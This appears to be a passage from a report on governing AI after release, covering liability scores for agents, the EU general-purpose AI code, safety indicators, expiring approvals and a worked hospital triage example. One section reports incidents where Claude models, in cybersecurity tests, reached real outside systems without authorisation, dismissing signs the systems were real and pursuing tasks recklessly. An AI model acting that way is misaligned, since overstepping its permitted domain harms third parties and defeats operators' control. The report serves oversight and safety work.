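O is 1 if the action was outside the declared domain and 0 if it was inside. P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time. H is 1 if the deployer materially failed any of seven conditions of proper care, such as keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter and rehearsing how to undo the agent's actions. Otherwise, H is 0. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices.

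In the false alarm, O is 1 and H is 0. If P is 0.9 and all three weights are 1, L is 1.1. In a second incident, the agent stayed inside its domain and the deployer met all seven conditions, but the chance of a timely override was only 0.3. This incident scores 0.7, so the false alarm looks worse. If the organisation lowers α to 0.2, the false alarm scores 0.3 and the second incident still scores 0.7, which reverses the order even though the facts are the same. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need calibration against records from real security centres, and that L is not a formula for damages.

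The score has arbitrary parts besides the weights. Kang and colleagues count the action as outside the domain because the domain did not mention the transfer. Under the permissive assumption Shakeri describes, any condition the domain leaves out is allowed, so O would be 0 and the α term would disappear. A deployer could lower its score by declaring a wider domain. The result also depends on how the action is classified. The scenario treats the agent's response as reversible, but one part of it, freezing an account on a critical system, is the paper's own example of a high-impact action. If the auditors had classified it that way, the agent would have needed approval from two people, and the deployer would presumably have failed the check on human oversight too.

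L also applies only to the deployer. For the supplier and the infrastructure provider, the method relies on listing each party's role, authority, duties and evidence, then checking which duty that party failed. This list is more useful than the score. In the scanner example, an investigator should be able to find in the records whether the hospital reported the new scanner, whether the maker had tested it or warned that it had not, and whether the vendor had announced changes to its image processing.

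The answers could show that the hospital, the maker and the vendor had all failed, but not how to split a bill of €100,000 among them. Any split would be a judgement, as when a court divides blame after a car crash. The three could agree on shares in their contracts before the scanner arrives, when none of them knows who will make the mistake.

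## Governing AI that keeps changing after release

The hospital, the AI maker and the scanner vendor could at least agree on what their tool was for. A general-purpose AI model may draft letters, write software and sort patients' messages, so it has no single, narrow purpose. Its provider may replace it several times a year, and the organisations that build on it add their own instructions, data and tools.

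### Models and agents without a fixed domain

The difficulty is greatest with agents, AI systems that act on a task by running programs, changing files or sending messages. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's life into four stages. Training gives it abilities, deployment connects it to tools and permissions, operation exposes it to live tasks, and during maintenance the models, interfaces and tools around it drift. A failure that appears in operation may have started earlier, for example when a deployer granted too much access. If an agent that drafts replies to patients misreads a message, a nurse can correct the draft. If the hospital later lets the agent cancel appointments, the same misreading could lead it to cancel a patient's surgery, even though the model hasn't changed.

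*VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, lists many things that can alter an agent's behaviour, including the underlying model, the prompts, the documents it searches, its tools and outside services. Nobody can test every combination, so the framework recommends choosing test scenarios by risk. Some agents also carry memories from one session to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such an agent may stop behaving as it did when it was approved, and recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on its reports. A useful operating domain for an agent therefore has to cover its tasks, what it can reach and what it remembers.

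### A boundary that existed only in words

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The stated operating domain included only simulated systems, but nothing prevented the models from reaching real ones.

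Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis it also blamed the models, which had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Better-behaved models might have stopped, but a safety case should not depend on a sentence in a prompt. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does not count building a safeguard as verifying it, and requires evidence that the safeguard works as strong as the evidence needed for the claim it protects.

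Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so the test plan was incomplete from the start. Anthropic was also slow to find the incidents. One dated from January 2026, but the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set of records containing it, which the company identified only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

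### What the EU code asks for after release

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how providers can meet the rules on systemic risk, which means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

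Before release, the provider writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is the closest thing a general-purpose model has to a written operating domain. After release, the provider should:

- monitor the model, for example through user feedback and incident reports, and give enough independent evaluators free access to it
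- run lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as a certain date or a wider group of users
- update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a listed condition, a new tool, a new use or a near miss
- finish that update, and a full risk assessment, *before* releasing a deliberate change that makes one necessary
- update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed

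The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider could therefore fail to notice an incident in its records for seven months without missing the deadline, so the deadlines achieve little unless providers search their records.

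Providers decide for themselves whether a change is "material" and how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must at least set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch. A larger gap is that the code covers models but not the systems other companies build with them. A hospital that gives an agent a new permission has no obligations to the AI Office under the code, and the model's provider may never learn of the change.

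Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That is reasonable while evaluation methods are still developing, but the code requires providers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a listed condition has already occurred.

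### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each attached to one claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that they are meant to reveal when a protection planned during design isn't working in use. A robotaxi maker might claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes and set a threshold of one entry per 1,000 closures passed. If the rate goes above that, the claim is false, and any argument that depends on it no longer holds. Passenger comfort could fall sharply without contradicting any safety claim, so a measure of it wouldn't be a safety performance indicator.

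A threshold gives only a yes or a no. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a graded alternative, in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty about a claim add up to 1. In the standard form of subjective logic, after *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations,

belief = r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 18 weeks without a breach, belief is 0.90 and uncertainty is 0.10. A breach in week 19 lowers belief only to 0.86. This drop suits a claim about a tolerable rate of small errors, but it would be far too slight for a claim that a car never drives into road workers.

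A car that fails to recognise a lane as closed might not record entering it. A maker should therefore test the indicator by counting how many of the entries that road crews report also appear in the cars' records.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case uses such measurements to keep the whole argument up to date. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) linked safety measurements to the risk model behind the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI that developers keep retraining and connecting to new tools. Every claim has a version number, every piece of evidence has a date, and developers compare each new version with the previous one. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, a claim might be that version 8 gives no more help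 with a cyberattack than version 7 did. As with Fibresolve, developers should keep an early version as the baseline.

*R-BED* treats a material change as a new claim that needs its own evidence, but does not require developers to repeat every test after every update, which would be impossible for a model that changes monthly. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a form of change impact analysis that uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to regenerate first.

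Targeted tests should work well when a deployer adds one tool or permission. They work less well when a provider retrains the model, because training can alter answers to questions unrelated to the intended change. Developers then also need to repeat a broad set of tests.

### Monitoring across companies

A model's provider sees only part of what happens to it after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments and AI safety institutes connect information about where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. Suppose three health apps each receive four complaints about wrong doses. Integration records could show that all three apps use the same model, and usage records could show whether the twelve complaints came from a thousand conversations or ten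 million.

Governments could request specific figures from AI companies and survey users for the rest. But people who know their conversations will be shared may avoid sensitive subjects, which are often those that matter for safety. The combined data would be most useful for spotting a common fault and much less reliable for estimating how often it occurs.

### Approvals that expire

Monitoring has little effect if an approval stays valid regardless of the findings. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, proposes that every governance document state which events end its validity, how long it stays valid if none of them occurs, and who must start the review. It argues that AI documents have "implicit permanent validity" by default. The EU code is a partial exception because of its six-monthly updates and list of conditions, but an outdated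 report does not automatically take a model off the market.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes making permission to operate a continuing status that a regulator can suspend after an incident or an unapproved change. Insurers and operators would see the same public record of that status.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out the mathematics of an expiring approval. It covers one fixed configuration, a declared mix of uses, a maximum failure rate and a limited number of tasks. A fallback, such as a human doing the work, takes over on an alarm, after an unapproved change or at expiry. The approval has to record the mix because the overall failure rate depends on it, as with the cat and dog classifier.

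Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, measure a change in the mix of tasks by adding up the changes in each task's share, whether up or down, and halving the total. In their example, a robot has four kinds of task with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94%. Their shares move from 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% to 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, a shift of 0.20. The overall success rate falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, although the robot is no worse at any task. deVadoss proves that such a fall cannot exceed the shift multiplied by the gap between the best and worst rates, here 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 percentage points. An operator can therefore calculate the largest possible fall before any new outcomes arrive, but only if it has tested every kind of task in the new mix and the success rate for each has stayed the same.

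Frequent updates create another statistical problem. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, and a provider submits 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. A regulator could halve the permitted error at each attempt, but eventually even good versions would have difficulty passing. deVadoss suggests an alternative in which passing a test restores some of the permitted error. This limits the proportion of approvals that are wrong instead of the chance of any wrong approval. He tested these ideas only on synthetic data, so their practical drawbacks are unknown.

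The record of conditional approvals in medicine is discouraging. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that for many drugs approved early on preliminary evidence, confirmatory trials were never completed or failed to show the expected benefit. Regulators will face pressure to extend an approval when patients already rely on the product. A smaller consequence, such as automatically ending approval for one patient group, is easier to enforce than withdrawing the whole tool.

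Yang and colleagues sensibly argue that a claim made before release does not lapse on the first day of service but is not "self-renewing" either. They would give each control an owner, a document, a measured quantity, a threshold, recorded evidence and a trigger that makes the evidence expire. They also cover conditions that outsiders control, such as the wireless signal, floor surface and lift software that a robot depends on in a building. A lift supplier can announce an update, but the wireless signal may weaken gradually as other devices arrive, so somebody has to measure it.

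### One scheme from several proposals

The following scheme combines ideas from these works, none of which proposes it in this form. The operator keeps a list of the assumptions behind its operating domain. Each assumption has an owner, a measured signal, a threshold, an automatic restriction, a named party who may lift that restriction, and a review date. An agent's list might include the assumption that it can reach only the test systems. Before each run, an independent check would test the agent's connections, and the run would not start if the check failed.

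In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department sees 60,000 patients a year, or about 165 a day. Its triage tool, built on a general-purpose language model, reads nurses' notes and measurements and ranks about three quarters of patients as able to wait. A miss is a patient whom the tool ranks as able to wait but who needs urgent care.

| Assumption | Owner | Signal | Threshold | Automatic restriction | Who may lift it | Review |
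|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the patients who now arrive | Head of emergency care | Monthly number from each group absent from the tests | More than 50 | Nurses triage that group without the tool | Patient safety committee | Every six months |
| The hospital has tested this version | Vendor | Version number on each result | Any difference | The tool returns to the tested version | Clinical safety officer | Each release |
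| Oxygen readings arrive as they did in testing | IT manager | Blank readings a day, normally about 10 | Fewer than 2 or more than 22 | Nurses recheck patients ranked as able to wait | Clinical safety officer | Every six months |
| The tool misses fewer than 2% of those it ranks as able to wait | Clinical safety officer | Audit of 1,000 of these patients | More than 12 misses | Nurses recheck patients ranked as able to wait | Patient safety committee | Yearly |

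The owner of the assumption is never allowed to lift a restriction, because the restriction may embarrass them or cost them money. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) also calls for a named person outside the team running the tool to be able to trigger a review. A patients' representative could have that power here.

Thresholds have to leave time to act. For a measurement that rises towards a dangerous limit, Yang and colleagues calculate the latest safe alarm level, ignoring measurement error, as

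limit − (fastest daily rise × days needed to respond)

If a robot's position error becomes dangerous at 0.50 metres, rises by at most 0.02 metres a day and takes seven days to correct, the alarm must sound by the time the error reaches 0.36 metres. If the error could rise by 0.08 metres a day, it could grow by 0.56 metres in those seven days, so no alarm threshold would leave enough time. The operator would have to respond faster or narrow the operating domain.

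#### March: a new patient group

A nearby maternity unit closes, and the number of pregnant patients rises from 15 a month to 200. The vendor originally defined the tool's domain as "adult emergency patients", which includes pregnant patients, although the tool had not been tested on them. Because that definition would cover any mix of adult patients, the hospital had replaced it with a list of patient groups that had test results. After about eight days, the count of patients from untested groups passes 50, and nurses begin to triage pregnant patients without the tool.

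The tool keeps running silently on this group. Over two months it ranks 300 pregnant patients as able to wait, and doctors reviewing these cases find 15 misses, or 5%, compared with about 1% for everyone else. Pregnant patients make up 4% of the total, so the combined rate for all patients would have been about 1.2%, well below the threshold. The committee keeps the restriction and changes the written domain to exclude pregnancy.

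The eight-day delay before the alarm was avoidable, because the health authority had known for months that the maternity unit would close. The hospital therefore adds a duty to ask its neighbours about planned changes.

#### June: a vendor update

The vendor releases a new version to correct a dangerous fault. The old version underestimates how ill patients on beta blockers are, because these drugs can keep the heart rate low even in serious illness. The version check is a safety measure, but here it delays the fix by stopping the hospital from adopting the update at once.

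The hospital can remove most of the danger on the same day by having nurses triage patients on beta blockers. It then follows the steps that Yang and colleagues recommend for updates: a silent run, a small trial, a comparison with the old version, and a decision to adopt the update or go back. During the two-week silent run, the versions disagree about 140 of some 2,300 patients, and doctors spend about 12 hours reviewing only those cases. They find that the old version alone missed six patients, four of them on beta blockers, and the new version alone missed two. These cases are too few to prove an overall improvement, but the fix appears to work and the doctors found no serious new fault. After a week's trial in one part of the department, the safety officer approves the update.

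If no simple restriction could contain the fault, waiting three weeks might be worse than adopting the update early. The hospital should run a short fixed set of tests, install the new version the same day, and keep the old one ready. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could settle the legal requirements for such changes in advance. The vendor's contract also has to guarantee access to the old version, which the provider of the underlying model may otherwise retire.

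#### October: a silent change in the data

The supplier of the hospital's monitors updates its software without telling anyone. When an oxygen reading is missing, the software now fills in 98%, a healthy value. Each record looks normal, and the number of blank readings falls from about 10 a day to none. A check that looked only for increases in missing data would not have flagged this. The hospital's check also has a lower limit, so it raises an alarm at the end of the first day.

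For three days, until the supplier repairs the feed, nurses recheck everyone the tool ranks as able to wait. Rechecking about 120 patients a day at two minutes each takes four hours. deVadoss points out that a count of the system's failures leaves out burdens like this, and so always favours withdrawing the system. The hospital should record the nurses' hours alongside the misses, or it cannot tell whether a restriction is worthwhile.

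The limits are wide to keep false alarms rare. If the alarm sounded whenever blanks fell below 3% or rose above 9% of patients, chance alone would set it off about three times a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. With limits of 2 and 22 patients, a false alarm should occur about once in five years, and the alarm would still sound on the first day if blanks stopped entirely. But a smaller change, such as a fall from ten blanks a day to six, could continue for months without setting it off.

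#### December: the audit

Doctors audit 1,000 randomly chosen patients whom the tool ranked as able to wait, and find 11 misses. Up to 12 misses would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 2%, by the exact test that deVadoss uses. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% would still fail the audit about one year in five, so a failed audit should lead to rechecks and a larger sample before anyone abandons the tool. The auditors choose the patients after triage so that neither staff nor the tool can treat audited cases differently.

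Auditing 1,000 cases at five minutes each takes 83 hours. The reviews in March and June and the rechecks in October bring the year's total to about 130 hours, not counting the patients whom nurses triaged without the tool. A large hospital can probably manage this. A hospital with a tenth of the patients would still need to audit 1,000 cases, which would be more than a fifth of all those its tool ranked as able to wait.

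Small hospitals therefore need to share the work of monitoring AI. Liu and Liu suggest regional resources and standard documents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, which monitors imaging AI across several facilities. A shared audit would still miss a fault in one hospital's data feed, so each hospital should also count the blank readings in its own feed.

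After the audit, the vendor asks the hospital to raise the permitted miss rate to 3%. Yang and colleagues would let only the authority that accepted the original risk loosen a threshold, and would require it to record the decision. Tightening a threshold would require less formality. If loosening were as easy, a series of small changes could keep every indicator within its limits while the tool became more dangerous.

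A regulator could not read every entry in such lists. Three restrictions a year at each of 500 hospitals would produce 1,500 notices, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) already warns that effective enforcement depends on properly resourced national authorities. Hospitals could keep most notices on file and send the regulator only those about loosened thresholds, restrictions that last more than three months, and faults likely to affect other sites. The regulator would then receive the notice about pregnant patients and could have the vendor change the intended use at every hospital, including those where no maternity unit has closed.
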